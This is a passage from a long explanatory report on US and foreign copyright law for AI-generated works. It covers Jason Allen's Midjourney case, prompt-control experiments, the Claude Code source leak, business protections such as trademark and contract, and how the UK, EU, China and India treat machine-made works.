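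Most of the government's evidence concerned how Midjourney worked at the time. The company's instructions advised short, simple prompts and warned that "anything you leave out will be randomized". A user who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get a cake. The government also reproduced images from the record. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green pitchers of different shapes and shades. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four bunnies, several with their ears up and one with an ear missing.

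These examples show that the prompts left many details open and that Midjourney sometimes didn't follow instructions. But most of the prompts were very short, and someone who specifies three features of a pitcher can't expect to control the rest. All twelve pictures did show a celadon owl pitcher, so the prompt determined something, even if only an idea. To find out whether a prompt determined any expression, a court would have to compare a long prompt with its results and see which details stayed the same.

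Nobody can do that for Allen's picture, because his prompts are not in the record. As in Thaler's case, the judge has to decide from the file the Office had. The government noted that Allen never claimed to have specified the number of people, the colors of the dresses or the position of the lights. It also argued that no description, "no matter how detailed", could have been enough, since some major elements would always be missing. That goes too far, because a photographer can hold copyright in a landscape without choosing every leaf. But the government doesn't need that claim on this record. Allen's secrecy about his prompts is the weakest part of his case, and an artist who wrote as many prompts and disclosed them would be better placed.

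The government's argument also has a weak point. It told the judge that nothing suggested Allen's first 623 prompts had affected how Midjourney processed the last one, and that at each stage he could only accept an entire image or try again. But the government also said he used the variations feature, which starts from a chosen image and keeps its general style and composition. This gave him a little more control than generating a new image from scratch. The earlier prompts may also have taught him which words worked, although a client who learns how to instruct an artist doesn't become the author of the artist's work.

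The government may also win partly because of how courts review agencies. It argues that the judge should interpret the Copyright Act independently but defer to the Office's findings of fact, including its finding that users lack control over Midjourney's output. If Martínez agrees, he could uphold the refusal as reasonable on the evidence without saying how he would have decided. If he thinks the Office misunderstood what "authorship" means, it gets no such deference. Even then, Allen might not get a registration, because the government argues that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't allow a court to grant what he is asking for.

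The Artificial Inventor Project's page still listed no ruling in August, and none has come to light as of early December.

### What is known about users' control

The parties chose the pictures in the court record, but experiments can measure control more systematically. In one experiment, researchers gave nearly 1,900 people a target image and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible in ten attempts, using only text. They randomly assigned each person to one of three systems without revealing which: OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that automatically rewrote the prompts.

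People who used DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than those who used DALL-E 2. About half of the improvement came from the better model, and the rest came from users responding to it with longer, more descriptive prompts. Automatic prompt rewriting removed 58 percent of the newer model's advantage.

The result about rewriting supports the Office, which had expected this kind of automation to reduce users' control. The result about longer prompts is harder to reconcile with the Office's view that revising a prompt only rolls the dice again, because better wording brought people closer to the target. Text therefore gives users some influence over a picture, and more with a better model.

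But the experiment can't show that the users were authors. They were copying someone else's picture, and a similarity score doesn't distinguish a match in subject from a match in expression. Two pictures of a red barn in snow may score as similar even if every line differs. The models are also old. In a test closer to the legal question, people would write down or sketch what they had in mind before they began, and others would judge which details of the final picture came from that plan. The test would have to use current systems, because the Office's premise is most open to doubt for them.

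### Do newer tools change the answer?

The government told the Colorado court that the case "does not concern newer generation AI models", released in early 2025, which can edit an image step by step in response to plain English. That leaves room to argue about those systems separately, and a victory over Allen would do little to settle how copyright law applies to them.

Conversational editing most seriously challenges the Copyright Office's reasoning. Suppose an illustrator generates a kitchen and then asks the system to move the lamp to the left, turn the chairs to face the window and put a cracked blue jug on the sill. If the system makes each change and leaves the rest of the picture alone, each instruction adds to the same picture, as a painter's dabs do, instead of producing a new one at random. The Office wrote in 2025 that entering a revised prompt does not appear "materially different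 in operation from inputting a single prompt". That fairly describes how Allen worked, but not how the illustrator works. The system still decides what the jug looks like, so her best claim is to the arrangement of the room.

The Office had already accepted much of this for *regional editing*, the technique Kent Keirsey used to make his registered picture. The Part 2 report includes an example from Midjourney's website, in which a user selects part of a picture of a meadow trail and replaces that part with a stream.

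Lee, on ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), called this part of the report a step in the right direction but disagreed that selecting and editing can be separated from iterative prompting. He has a point. To replace the trail with a stream, the user marks an area and writes another prompt, and the system fills that area much as it filled the original image. The Office can reply that marking the area is decisive because it fixes where something goes. But someone who achieves the same placement by typing "put the stream on the left, below the trees" should then have the same claim to authorship, if the system reliably puts the stream there.

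Reference images can also support a claim of authorship, depending on who made them. A user who uploads her own drawing is in Kashtanova's position. If she uploads someone else's photograph to set the pose or mood, she narrows the range of possible outputs but adds no expression of her own. However, her choice and combination of several references might count as a creative selection.

AI agents could strengthen the Office's position. An agent can take a goal such as "make me a poster for a jazz festival", write its own prompts, compare the results and deliver the one it rates highest. The client then contributes even less than Allen, who at least wrote the prompts and chose the picture. But another client could use the same agent and reject its first layout, move the saxophonist, sketch the lettering and approve each change. The second client could qualify as an author even if the first does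 not, so an examiner would need to see what each told the agent to do as well as which software they used.

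## How did artists, creators and businesses respond, and what can they protect?

Thaler told CNET that he saw the denial as "a philosophical milestone rather than a defeat". *A Long-Running AI Copyright Question Gets an Answer as Supreme Court Stays Mum* (Gallaga, 2026) reports that he did not know whether he would take further legal action. He said that by bringing DABUS into the legal system he had confronted the question of whether machines "could genuinely originate ideas". The courts in his copyright case did not decide that question.

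Gallaga also reports that Thaler is certain that copyright law, as written, is intended to exclude nonhuman inventors. Thaler's petition argued the opposite, so Gallaga may have paraphrased him incorrectly. Abbott can challenge the Copyright Office again in Colorado, where he represents Jason Allen.

Others read the denial according to their trade. Rehs Galleries' *Supreme Court Ends AI Art Legal Battle* (2026), a note from a New York art dealer, reported that an AI program cannot be credited as the author of a copyrighted work. In W&V, Max Anzile, who owns an agency that sells human ideas to advertisers, took the denial as a sign that true creativity is inseparable from human life and its shortcomings. This is a view about art rather than law, and it suits his business.

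In the sponsored article that ran in Montana newspapers, Webber called it "the Good News" for marketers, and the page's title calls the public domain "the Safe Bet". It is only partly safe. If nobody owns an image, its maker can't sue a marketer for using it, but the image may still resemble a cartoon character or logo that somebody owns.

Software developers had more reason to be dissatisfied. The Build's *Thaler Is Dead. The AI Copyright Argument Isn't* pointed out that the courts in Thaler's case ruled only on works whose sole author is a machine, and that "the questions that actually affect working developers are all the other ones".

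### What creators thought before the denial

The trade bodies' positions discussed here, including those of the Motion Picture Association and the Authors Guild on prompts, predate the denial. The surveys also predate it, or at least include no questions about Thaler.

Many artists who oppose AI had no AI-generated work to protect. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 99 percent disliked generative AI and 85 percent never used it in their work. Four in five thought they were competing with it, and 54 percent said it had reduced their income.

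Those numbers probably don't represent the whole profession. The researchers recruited partly through the network of the first author, who is also an illustrator, and they warn that a survey about AI's effects on work may attract people with strong complaints. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) gives a very different picture. Of about 250 artists, 61 percent saw AI models as a threat to art workers, but 46 percent also saw them as a positive development in art.

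Of the same artists, 44 percent thought they should own AI-generated artwork in their style, and 36 percent did not. The ruling against Thaler doesn't give the first group ownership. Copyright doesn't protect a style, and if the person who prompted a picture can't own it, ownership doesn't pass to the artist it imitates.

Members of the public are more willing than the Copyright Office to regard prompters as authors. For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024) ran an AI art competition with 432 non-experts. These people generated pictures, judged them or did both, and the ten best entries won money. The AI model's users and the artists whose work had trained it were the most likely to be named as authors. Participants were less likely to name the model itself, which is what Thaler had done. People who had made pictures were less inclined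 to call themselves authors than the judges were to call them authors.

Writers and publishers have mostly worried about what goes into AI systems, not who owns what comes out:

- Authors Guild researchers surveyed more than 1,700 authors in 2023, and 90 percent wanted payment when companies train AI on their work.
- More than 70 authors, including Dennis Lehane and Lauren Groff, asked publishers in an open letter to limit their use of AI, according to Michigan Public's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (2025).
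- In a 2025 survey of 559 book professionals in the United States and Canada, 86 percent named inadequate controls on the use of copyrighted material as a concern, according to Milliot (2026), in *New Report Weighs Pros and Cons of AI*.

Writers who use AI often use it in ways that don't affect their copyright. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely* reports that a third of the novelists surveyed used AI, mainly for "non-creative" tasks such as looking things up. A novelist who uses a chatbot to check a date is still the author of the book's text.

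### What can still stop copying?

Under current US law, anyone may copy a wholly AI-generated image without infringing a copyright in it. The law firm Reed Smith suggests several other forms of protection in its note on the Court's refusal to hear the case. Law firms sell help with all of them, so the limits of these protections deserve as much attention as their uses.

| Protection | What it can stop | Main limit |
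|---|---|---|
| Trademark | A competitor using the image as its own brand | Uses that don't confuse buyers are usually allowed |
| Contract | Copying by a customer, employee or freelancer who agreed not to | It doesn't bind strangers |
| Trade secret | Theft or unauthorized disclosure of confidential material | It ends when the material becomes generally known |
| Copyright in human-made parts | Copying of those parts | The AI-generated parts remain free |
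| Design patent | Copying of a product's new ornamental appearance | It requires an application and a human inventor |

A design patent is the least promising substitute for copyright when no human contributed to the work. *Thaler v. Vidal* held that the Patent Act requires an inventor to be a natural person, so a design that a machine conceived alone lacks the human creator it needs, as Thaler's picture did under copyright law.

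Contracts also offer incomplete protection. A stock-image website can make its customers promise not to redistribute AI pictures, but that promise doesn't bind someone who finds one on a customer's blog. Some courts refuse to enforce a contract term that merely prohibits what copyright would prohibit.

### A company logo

Suppose a coffee roaster asks an image generator for a heron holding a coffee branch, picks one of the results and prints it unchanged on its bags. Under the Copyright Office's approach, the roaster has no copyright in the heron. It can still have a trademark, because trademark rights come from using the image to identify the seller, regardless of who or what drew it.

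The Supreme Court explained this in the *Trade-Mark Cases* of 1879, one of the two decisions the Copyright Office's examiner relied on to refuse Thaler's application. The Court held that Congress could not protect trademarks under its power over authors' writings, because a trademark needs "no fancy or imagination, no genius, no laborious thought". A trademark depends on being the first to use the sign, so the decision supports protecting the heron as a trademark.

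Trademark protection depends on how the copier uses the heron. If another roaster puts it on its own coffee, buyers may confuse the two companies, and the first roaster can sue. Without federal registration, the first roaster's rights would probably extend only to the area where customers know the brand, so registering the mark is worth the fee.

If a poster company sells the heron as a kitchen print, the roaster's trademark probably won't stop it, as copyright would have, because few buyers will think the roaster made the print. The roaster can't count on a broader reading of trademark law either, since the Supreme Court warned in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) against using it as a kind of copyright. If the roaster abandons the heron for a new logo, its trademark rights in the heron will eventually lapse.

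A designer could improve the roaster's position by redrawing the bird and adding her own lettering and background. The roaster could then own the copyright in her additions if she is its employee or signs them over. This may not help much if a company only wants to stop rivals from passing off their coffee as its own, but copyright is much more useful to one that plans to sell mugs, toys and T-shirts with the heron on them, because customers buy those for the picture.

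### Software that AI wrote

On March 31, 2026, the AI company Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) reports that the code ran to 512,000 lines in 1,906 files, and that copies appeared in more than 8,100 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. The code controls how the assistant works with the underlying AI model, which did not leak.

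Anthropic sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which gives websites a strong incentive to remove material when a copyright owner complains. But remarks by its own staff had given critics reason to question whether a copyright existed. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had said that Claude had written 100 percent of his code for more than two months and that he did not make "even small edits by hand". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic stop boasting its "100% vibe coded" computer programs* (2026) collected such remarks. "Vibe coding" means having AI write a program from plain-language instructions.

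Edward Lee, who runs that blog, thinks the Copyright Office is wrong about prompts, but he called it "a really bad idea" for companies to boast like this before the courts have ruled. He noted that nobody outside the company knows whether AI wrote all 512,000 lines. Cherny was talking mainly about his own recent work, and human programmers may have written older parts or creatively arranged the code as a whole.

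The legal difference shows most clearly in what other people did, or could do, with the leaked code:

| What someone does | If people wrote the code | If AI wrote nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Posts an exact copy | Probably infringes copyright | May infringe only in the human-made parts, if there are any |
| Has AI rewrite it in another programming language | May infringe, depending on how closely the new version follows the old | Probably doesn't infringe if the human-made parts are gone |
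| Studies it and writes a different program that does the same job | Usually doesn't infringe | Doesn't infringe |

The situation in the second row has already occurred. O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* reports that a developer used an AI tool to rewrite the program in Python by the next morning, and that 100,000 GitHub users marked the new version as a favorite in a day. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), the takedown campaign removed direct copies but not rewritten ones.

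Copyright in software can extend beyond the literal text, just as copyright in a novel extends to translations and close paraphrases. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, oversimplifies in writing that copyright covers code only as written and stops applying once somebody changes the order of operations. Programmers who want to reproduce a rival's product safely have traditionally worked in a "clean room", where the people writing the new code never see the old. No court has decided whether an AI system's version can count as independent when someone gave the system the original to work from.

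The law firm Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) states that largely vibe-coded (AI-written) software "is not protectable expression under copyright law", although it adds that human selection, arrangement and editing may qualify. The first statement goes further than any ruling. But developers who prompt AI for code may have a weaker claim to copyright than artists who prompt it for art. An instruction such as "save the file every thirty seconds" describes a function, and section 102(b) of the Copyright Act does not protect functions, even when a person writes the code.

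The lack of copyright matters most for code that outsiders can see. A bank that runs AI-written software on its own servers can treat the code as a trade secret and may never need copyright. A company that sends its program to customers' computers has more to lose, because some customers can reverse-engineer it. The company can forbid that by contract, but the contract won't bind somebody who downloads a leaked copy.

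Open-source developers let anyone use their code on conditions, such as sharing any improvements. They enforce those conditions mainly through copyright, so a project that AI wrote almost entirely may be unable to hold users to its license. AI-written code can be legally risky to use even if it has no copyright of its own, because a model can reproduce code that somebody else owns. O'Reilly says one of the main questions a company should ask is whether there could be hidden open-source code in what the AI wrote.

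If someone had disputed one of Anthropic's notices, the company might have had to sue to keep the copy offline. It would first have needed to register the copyright or be refused registration, and on the application form it would have been asked to exclude the parts that AI wrote. Ball thinks Anthropic may prefer not to make the leak a test case.

### How AI use comes up in a lawsuit

A lawsuit lets the other side investigate how a work was made. Suppose a publisher sues a shop for copying a poster, and the poster's copyright registration names an employee as the author without mentioning AI. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, the shop's lawyers can ask for the working files, the employee's messages and the account history from any image generator. Public remarks, like Kris Kashtanova's posts about *Zarya of the Dawn*, are even easier to find.

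The shop could then attack the registration in two ways. First, it could argue that the publisher has no copyright in the parts of the poster the shop copied, because a machine made them. If the publisher registered early, a court would presume the copyright is valid, but a log showing one short prompt and an unedited result would be strong evidence that it isn't. This argument could succeed even if the publisher made an honest mistake, because a mistake about authorship can't create a copyright.

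The shop could also argue that the publisher knowingly hid the use of AI and that the Office would otherwise have refused registration. Section 411(b) of the Copyright Act requires the court to ask the Register of Copyrights whether the Office would have refused.

If the shop succeeds, the publisher may be able to register its human-made contributions correctly and sue again, but it may have lost the chance to claim statutory damages. The court can also order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees. A small company that hid the origin of the background might therefore drop a good claim over its hand-drawn lettering.

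A plaintiff can also accuse the defendant of using AI to copy a work. A freelance artist claimed that Hachette had used AI to turn his artwork into covers for novels by Sandra Brown. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims in July 2026 because the artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art. The alleged use of AI did not make the publisher liable, and it would not have excused copying.

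### What companies do now

Some companies were responding to doubts about copyright in AI-generated work more than two years before the Supreme Court turned Thaler away. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios, AI can't be a writer, and a studio must tell a writer if material it hands over is AI-generated. The studio can also reject a writer's use of AI that could harm the script's copyrightability.

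Online stores require disclosure of AI use for other reasons. Amazon has required authors who publish through its Kindle service to report AI-generated text, images and translations since September 2023. Valve, which runs the video game store Steam, introduced a similar rule for developers in January 2024. Neither rule follows copyright law. For example, Amazon counts text as AI-generated even if the author has edited it substantially, whereas the Copyright Office would register the author's creative edits.

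Artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues described how such rules affect freelancers. About a third said clients or bosses discouraged them from using AI, often because of concerns about copyright, quality or reputation, and about as many said clients or bosses encouraged it. One illustrator said publishing clients "strongly enforce against" it, while advertisers were more relaxed. A scientific illustrator called being caught with AI art "a death sentence" because art directors would blacklist the artist. These are the artists' accounts rather than the companies' written policies.

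Some artists reported that clients gave them AI-generated pictures as a starting point for commissions. If an artist follows such a picture closely, the client may get less copyright than it thinks it paid for, even if the artist used no AI. A clause that transfers "all copyright" in a picture can transfer only the copyright that exists. A sensible contract would therefore require both sides to disclose AI material and set out what happens if part of the finished work turns out to have no copyright.

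Reed Smith advises businesses to keep prompts, drafts and records of edits, and to have people make creative decisions at set stages. Sterne Kessler's *Cert. Denied, But One Thing is Cert-ain* likewise tells lawyers to have clients document their contributions. The advice is sound, though these firms charge for carrying it out. A sketch or a layered Photoshop file is more useful than a list of prompts because it can show which lines a person drew. A list of 600 prompts shows effort, which copyright doesn't protect, and may help the other side prove that the machine did the rest. The list would become more useful if Allen won his case.

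Some artists instead keep records to prove that they didn't use AI. One survey respondent, who had seen artists falsely accused of using it, now films most work in progress. The videos would also be strong evidence of authorship in court.

### Does the lack of copyright deter businesses?

Thaler's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the Copyright Office's policy discourages investment in AI. If the effect were strong, companies should hesitate to use AI for things they want to own. Anthropic did not hesitate to use it for its programming assistant, an important product, though it had every opportunity to learn the Office's views. The official count of registrations for works with disclosed AI material also rose from hundreds to more than 7,000, even though the applicants knew the AI-generated parts would not be protected. Of the visual artists surveyed, 45 percent came across AI-generated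 images daily in their work.

The policy may still deter some people, since AI use might have grown faster with copyright. The book trade looks more cautious. In a survey by the Book Industry Study Group, only 4 percent of respondents reported using AI for translation, according to Publishers Weekly's *Book Industry Is Divided Over AI Adoption, Says BISG Survey*. Publishers have reason to care about copyright in translations, because they make their money by selling copies that nobody else may print. But they may also worry about quality or angering translators and readers, and the survey can't separate these motives.

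The deterrent is probably real, but mainly for businesses that sell or license the work itself, such as publishers and film studios. An advertiser loses little if someone copies a picture after its six-week campaign has ended. For a software company, being first and keeping the code secret may matter more than the right to sue, at least until the code leaks.

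## Do other countries protect works made by AI?

In his last Supreme Court brief, Abbott wrote that China and the United Kingdom "already permit copyright protection for AI-generated works". A British statute does cover works with no human author, though the courts have hardly tested it. Chinese courts have protected AI-generated pictures only when a person's choices shaped them, so their rulings would not have helped Thaler. Neither country treats a machine as an author. India, which Abbott's brief did not mention, offers the closest comparison. Thaler applied to register the same picture there and turned down a chance to correct his application.

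### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works "generated by a computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". Under section 9(3), the author is whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the copyright lasts for 50 years from the work's creation. The government thinks the author of a work made with a general-purpose AI system will usually be the person who prompted the system.

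Parliament had AI in mind when it passed this rule. Lord Young, the minister responsible, called the bill "the first copyright legislation anywhere in the world" to deal specifically with AI, and hoped it would give investors confidence. The government was also thinking of things like weather maps and statistical data.

Section 9(3) is hard to apply because it covers only original works. Since 1988, the courts have come to define an original work as its "author's own intellectual creation", which reflects the author's personality and creative choices. A work with no human author seems unable to pass that test. The government doubts a court would rule that the section can never apply, because Parliament clearly intended it to have some effect. But it admits that nobody knows what an original, wholly machine-made work would be. A court could solve the problem by using an easier test for computer-generated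 works, such as whether the work is more than a copy or a trivial variation.

The UK has no copyright register, so Thaler could not have applied to register the picture there. He would have had to sue someone for copying it and claim that he was its author because he had built and run the machine. Under section 9(3), he could not have named the machine as the author.

On March 18, 2026, about two weeks after the US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case, the government proposed to remove the protection unless evidence of its value emerged. Most responses to an online survey came from the creative industries and many followed a template, so it means little that 78 percent of those who answered the questions on this subject opposed keeping the protection. It matters more that the government found hardly any evidence of anyone using it. OpenAI said removal would not affect the company,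 which does not claim copyright in its systems' output. However, 41 percent of those who answered a question about their own organization expected removal to harm it, often because they thought the change would cause confusion.

The law firm RPC reported in *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* that repealing section 9(3) was still the government's preferred option. In October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, wrote to a minister that the government had "yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take". In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked which department was now responsible for the subject. The letter did not mention section 9(3), but it suggests that repeal is not close.

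Even if Parliament repealed section 9(3), British law would protect some AI output that American law does not. It gives the producers of sound recordings and films a copyright that rewards their investment, whether or not anyone was creative. Recordings of birdsong and of AI-generated songs both qualify. After a repeal, the producer of a recorded AI song could still stop people from copying the recording, but anyone could perform the tune.

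The British test for originality came from European Union law, and the EU has no equivalent of section 9(3). People there can have copyright in works they make with AI's help if the works express their own free and creative choices. The UK government thinks wholly AI-generated works are unlikely to qualify. The law professor Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, agrees that the EU's standard "implies a human mind". Thaler's picture would probably have no copyright in any EU country if it was made the way he says it was.

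### China

China has no special rule for computer-generated works, so its courts have had to apply ordinary copyright law. The Beijing Internet Court issued the first ruling in favor of an AI user, *Li v. Liu*, on November 27, 2023. Li had generated a picture and posted it on social media. Liu cropped out Li's watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article on another platform, according to CMS's *Li v Liu, 27 November 2023*. The court found infringement because Li had determined some of the picture's details through prompts. The law firm Baker Botts' *Chinese Court Recognizes User as Copyright Owner of AI-generated Content* explains that the copyright belonged to Li, not to the AI system.

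This ruling gives more weight to prompts than the US Copyright Office does, so it would be more useful to Jason Allen than to Thaler. The same is true of the ruling Abbott apparently cited, which a court in Changshu announced in March 2025. According to the legal website Global Law Experts, that court protected a picture because the AI's user had written prompts, chosen among several results and edited one.

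At about the same time, a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect three pictures of butterfly chairs. The decision seems to have depended on evidence. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the plaintiff could not prove any distinctive choices or changes, and that refining prompts and adjusting settings could have counted in the plaintiff's favor. *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright* (Asia Business Daily) instead presented the decision as a rule against pictures that people make only by entering prompts.

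Chinese courts have since become stricter. In September 2025, the Beijing Internet Court announced that it had rejected a claim over a picture of a cat pendant. According to the National Law Review's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (2025), the court requires authors to explain their creative thinking, their prompts and how they selected and modified the results, and to submit evidence. Allen might well have lost there too, because he refused to give the US Copyright Office his exact prompts.

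The Chinese lawyers Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Intellectual Property 2026* that a Shanghai court went further that November and held that prompts written as an unstructured list were only ideas. They add that a claim is weaker if the user cannot reproduce the picture from the same prompts. That is a questionable test of authorship, since a photographer usually can't repeat a street scene either.

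Chinese courts have been more willing to protect short dramas that companies make with AI. A Guangzhou court sentenced two people for recording and reselling more than 1,700 of them, and Rouse's *China Court Decision On AI Copyright Creation And Copying* (2026) links the protection to significant human intellectual effort. In Wuhan, a company released a 47-episode drama and found the next day that another firm had reposted all of it under a new title, with advertisements. The Chinese news site Sina reported in September 2026 that the court held the second firm liable.

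Local courts made these decisions, which do not bind courts elsewhere in China. The country's highest court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes on September 7, 2026. They cover copyright, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026), and could make later rulings more consistent.

Abbott's statement about China is therefore true of pictures that people shape with AI. No court in these cases protected a work whose owner said a machine had made it alone.

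### Thaler's application in India

India is apparently the only other country where Thaler has sought copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". The Indian news site ThePrint reported in April 2026 that his copyright campaign was limited to the United States and India. An article on Mondaq refers to refusals in the United States "and elsewhere", but names no other country.

Thaler applied in India in the spring of 2022. He named DABUS as the author and himself as the owner, although his US application had credited the same picture to the "Creativity Machine". The application was still pending four years later, when the Delhi High Court ordered the Copyright Office to decide it within eight weeks. The Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, rejected it on August 31, 2026, after three hearings.

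Ankit Sahni, who was one of Thaler's lawyers, is suing the US Copyright Office over his restyled sunset photograph. He had already tried to register an AI system as an author in India. *Who owns the machine's imagination?* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the Indian office briefly listed the painting app RAGHAV as his co-author, then withdrew that status, leaving him as sole author.

India's Copyright Act names "the person who causes the work to be created" as the author of a computer-generated work. To show who that was, Thaler gave a much fuller account of the picture's origin than he had given the US Copyright Office. The Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026) records that he trained DABUS on his own photographs, along with selected thesaurus entries and English sentences, and wrote short descriptions to link the pictures to the words. He said that the system then made the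 picture without a text prompt, as Mayer Brown's corrected note also reported.

Pandit held that the picture was original enough for copyright because nothing showed that it was a copy, and its arrangement of shapes and colors had the small amount of creativity that Indian law requires. Pandit also held that Thaler was the person who had caused it to be created, because he had built and configured the system, supplied its material and started the process. Owning or designing a machine would not have been enough without a connection to the particular work.

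Thaler argued against this second finding, even though it favored him. He said DABUS was the "immediate and operative cause" of the picture and he was only an earlier cause. He pointed out that Indian law can treat a company as the author of a film. Pandit answered that a company is already a legal person, whereas DABUS cannot own a copyright or transfer one to Thaler. Indian law also recognizes Hindu idols as legal persons for limited purposes, but Pandit found that it does not give software that status.

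At the last hearing, the Office offered to let Thaler name himself as the author. He would agree only if the register also recognized DABUS as the system that generated the picture. He had similarly credited DABUS on the British patent form that named him as inventor. Pandit refused to rewrite the application for him but left him free to seek registration with the correct details.

Thaler lost in both India and the United States, but ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *India Copyright Office rules Thaler, not AI, can be author* (2026) is right that he "fared much better" in India. The Indian office accepted that the picture could have copyright, but objected to the name he gave as author, which he could have changed.

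In *Originality Without Authorship*, two Indian law students, Nanda and Subramanian (2026), argue that Pandit made authorship too easy. The order relies partly on American cases, including *Sarony*, that treat the "mastermind" behind a work as its author. They object that starting a process is not the same as controlling what the result looks like. They are right about the American cases, since the photographer in *Sarony* chose the pose and the light. But Pandit used those cases only as guidance and based the decision on the Indian statute, under which the author is whoever *caused* the work. If the statute required control over every detail, it would hardly need a separate rule for computer-generated works.

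Thaler appealed the decision, and on November 26, 2026, the Delhi High Court asked the Registrar to respond (Thyagarajan, *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*). The next hearing is due in March 2027. Thaler is still trying to have DABUS recognized as the author, so he may again fail to get a registration that he could probably have had in his own name.

### When a work has copyright in only one country

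Each country normally applies its own law to copying within its borders. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, members must generally protect foreign works as they protect their own, even if a work has no copyright where it came from. This duty may not extend to works with no human author. Elmahjub argues that the treaty assumes a human creator, because it ties the length of copyright to the author's life. A country can still choose to protect such works.

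Suppose an American company's AI system generates a poster without any human creativity. If section 9(3) covers the poster, the company could stop a printer in Leeds from copying it, but not a printer in Ohio. If a website offers copies in both countries, the company might get the website to stop supplying British customers, but the website could still supply American ones.

A British company with a similar poster would be in the same position. That weakens Abbott's argument that American businesses are at a "competitive disadvantage", because protection usually depends on where the copying happens, not on the owner's nationality.

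The table assumes that Thaler made the same claim everywhere, with a machine as author and no prompts or editing of his own.

| Place | Who counts as the author | What that person must do | Would Thaler's claim have succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human creator, or the employer in a work made for hire | Determine enough of the work's expression | No |
| United Kingdom | For a work with no human author, the person who made the necessary arrangements | Make those arrangements, though the originality test is unsettled | Not with a machine as author, but he might have copyright himself |
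| European Union | A human creator | Make free and creative choices that the work expresses | No |
| China | The user whose choices shaped the work | Make distinctive choices and be able to prove them | No |
| India | For a computer-generated work, the person who caused it to be created | In the Registrar's view, play a direct part in bringing about the particular work | No, but he could probably have registered the picture in his own name |

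## Could Congress protect works with no human author, and should it?

The D.C. Circuit based its ruling on the Copyright Act alone, which Congress can amend. The court wrote that if the human authorship requirement ever held back original work, that would be "a policy argument for Congress to address". But Congress must act within the Constitution, and the court declined to decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author.

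### Who are the Constitution's "Authors"?

The Constitution lets Congress promote progress by giving "Authors and Inventors" exclusive rights, for a limited time, to their "respective Writings and Discoveries". The Copyright Office argued in the appeals court that this clause limits copyright to works by human beings. On that view, Congress could not protect a machine-made picture by copyright even if it amended the Copyright Act to let machines be authors.

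The government's position was a little awkward. In its *Brief for Appellees* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice also complained that Thaler was drawing judges into "a policy debate properly resolved by Congress, not the judiciary", but Congress has much less to debate if the Constitution requires a human author. In the Supreme Court, the department relied entirely on the statute, as Crouch observed.

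The two conservative groups that wanted the justices to settle the question compared it to *Feist*, the telephone directory case, in which the Court held that the Constitution, as well as the statute, requires originality for copyright. Schlafly, the groups' lawyer, argued that authorship should also be a constitutional requirement, since the Copyright Clause mentions authors. The clause doesn't mention originality, so the comparison is a good one, but it doesn't show that an author must be human.

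Schlafly also found it implausible that Congress meant something different by "author" in the Act than the Constitution does. That argument is weaker, because Congress need not use all its power. It added photographs to the copyright statute only in 1865, though the clause had not changed.

Others think Congress may define authors broadly. Duane Valz wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office that the framers may never have imagined authors who were not natural persons, but that Congress could still "deem them such". Supporters can point to *Sarony*, in which the Supreme Court accepted a photograph as a "writing". They can also point to companies, although people still create the works that companies own.

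Most commenters who addressed the question agreed with the Office that the Constitution requires a human author. Abbott told the Office that the public interest "trumps any direct benefit to authors". The clause is meant to benefit the public, but it also specifies how, by giving rights to authors. A law that named a system's user as the author would therefore be easier to defend than one that named the machine.

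Congress might also try to avoid the clause by relying on its power over interstate commerce, which is the basis of federal trademark law. It is uncertain whether that power could support a right so similar to copyright.

Schlafly also raised a free-speech objection. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, and he feared that investors would use AI to generate both works and lawsuits in bulk. Copyright forbids only copying, so a person who independently draws a similar picture has not infringed. But that person may have to pay a lawyer to prove it, and the owner of a hundred million generated pictures would have many opportunities to sue.

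He also argued that fair use, which permits some copying without permission, rests on the author's implied consent, and a machine can't consent. This argument is less persuasive, because fair use under the Act doesn't depend on whether the author would have agreed.

Courts do not need to settle the constitutional question as long as they read the Copyright Act as requiring a human author. They would probably have to if Congress protected machine-made works and a copyright owner sued someone for copying one.

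### The case for protection

The fullest economic argument for protection came from Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues. They acknowledged that two traditional justifications for copyright, that people deserve the fruits of their labor and that a work expresses its author's personality, are "not as applicable to AI". Elmahjub, who opposes protection, rejects both for raw AI output, so the dispute is mostly about incentives.

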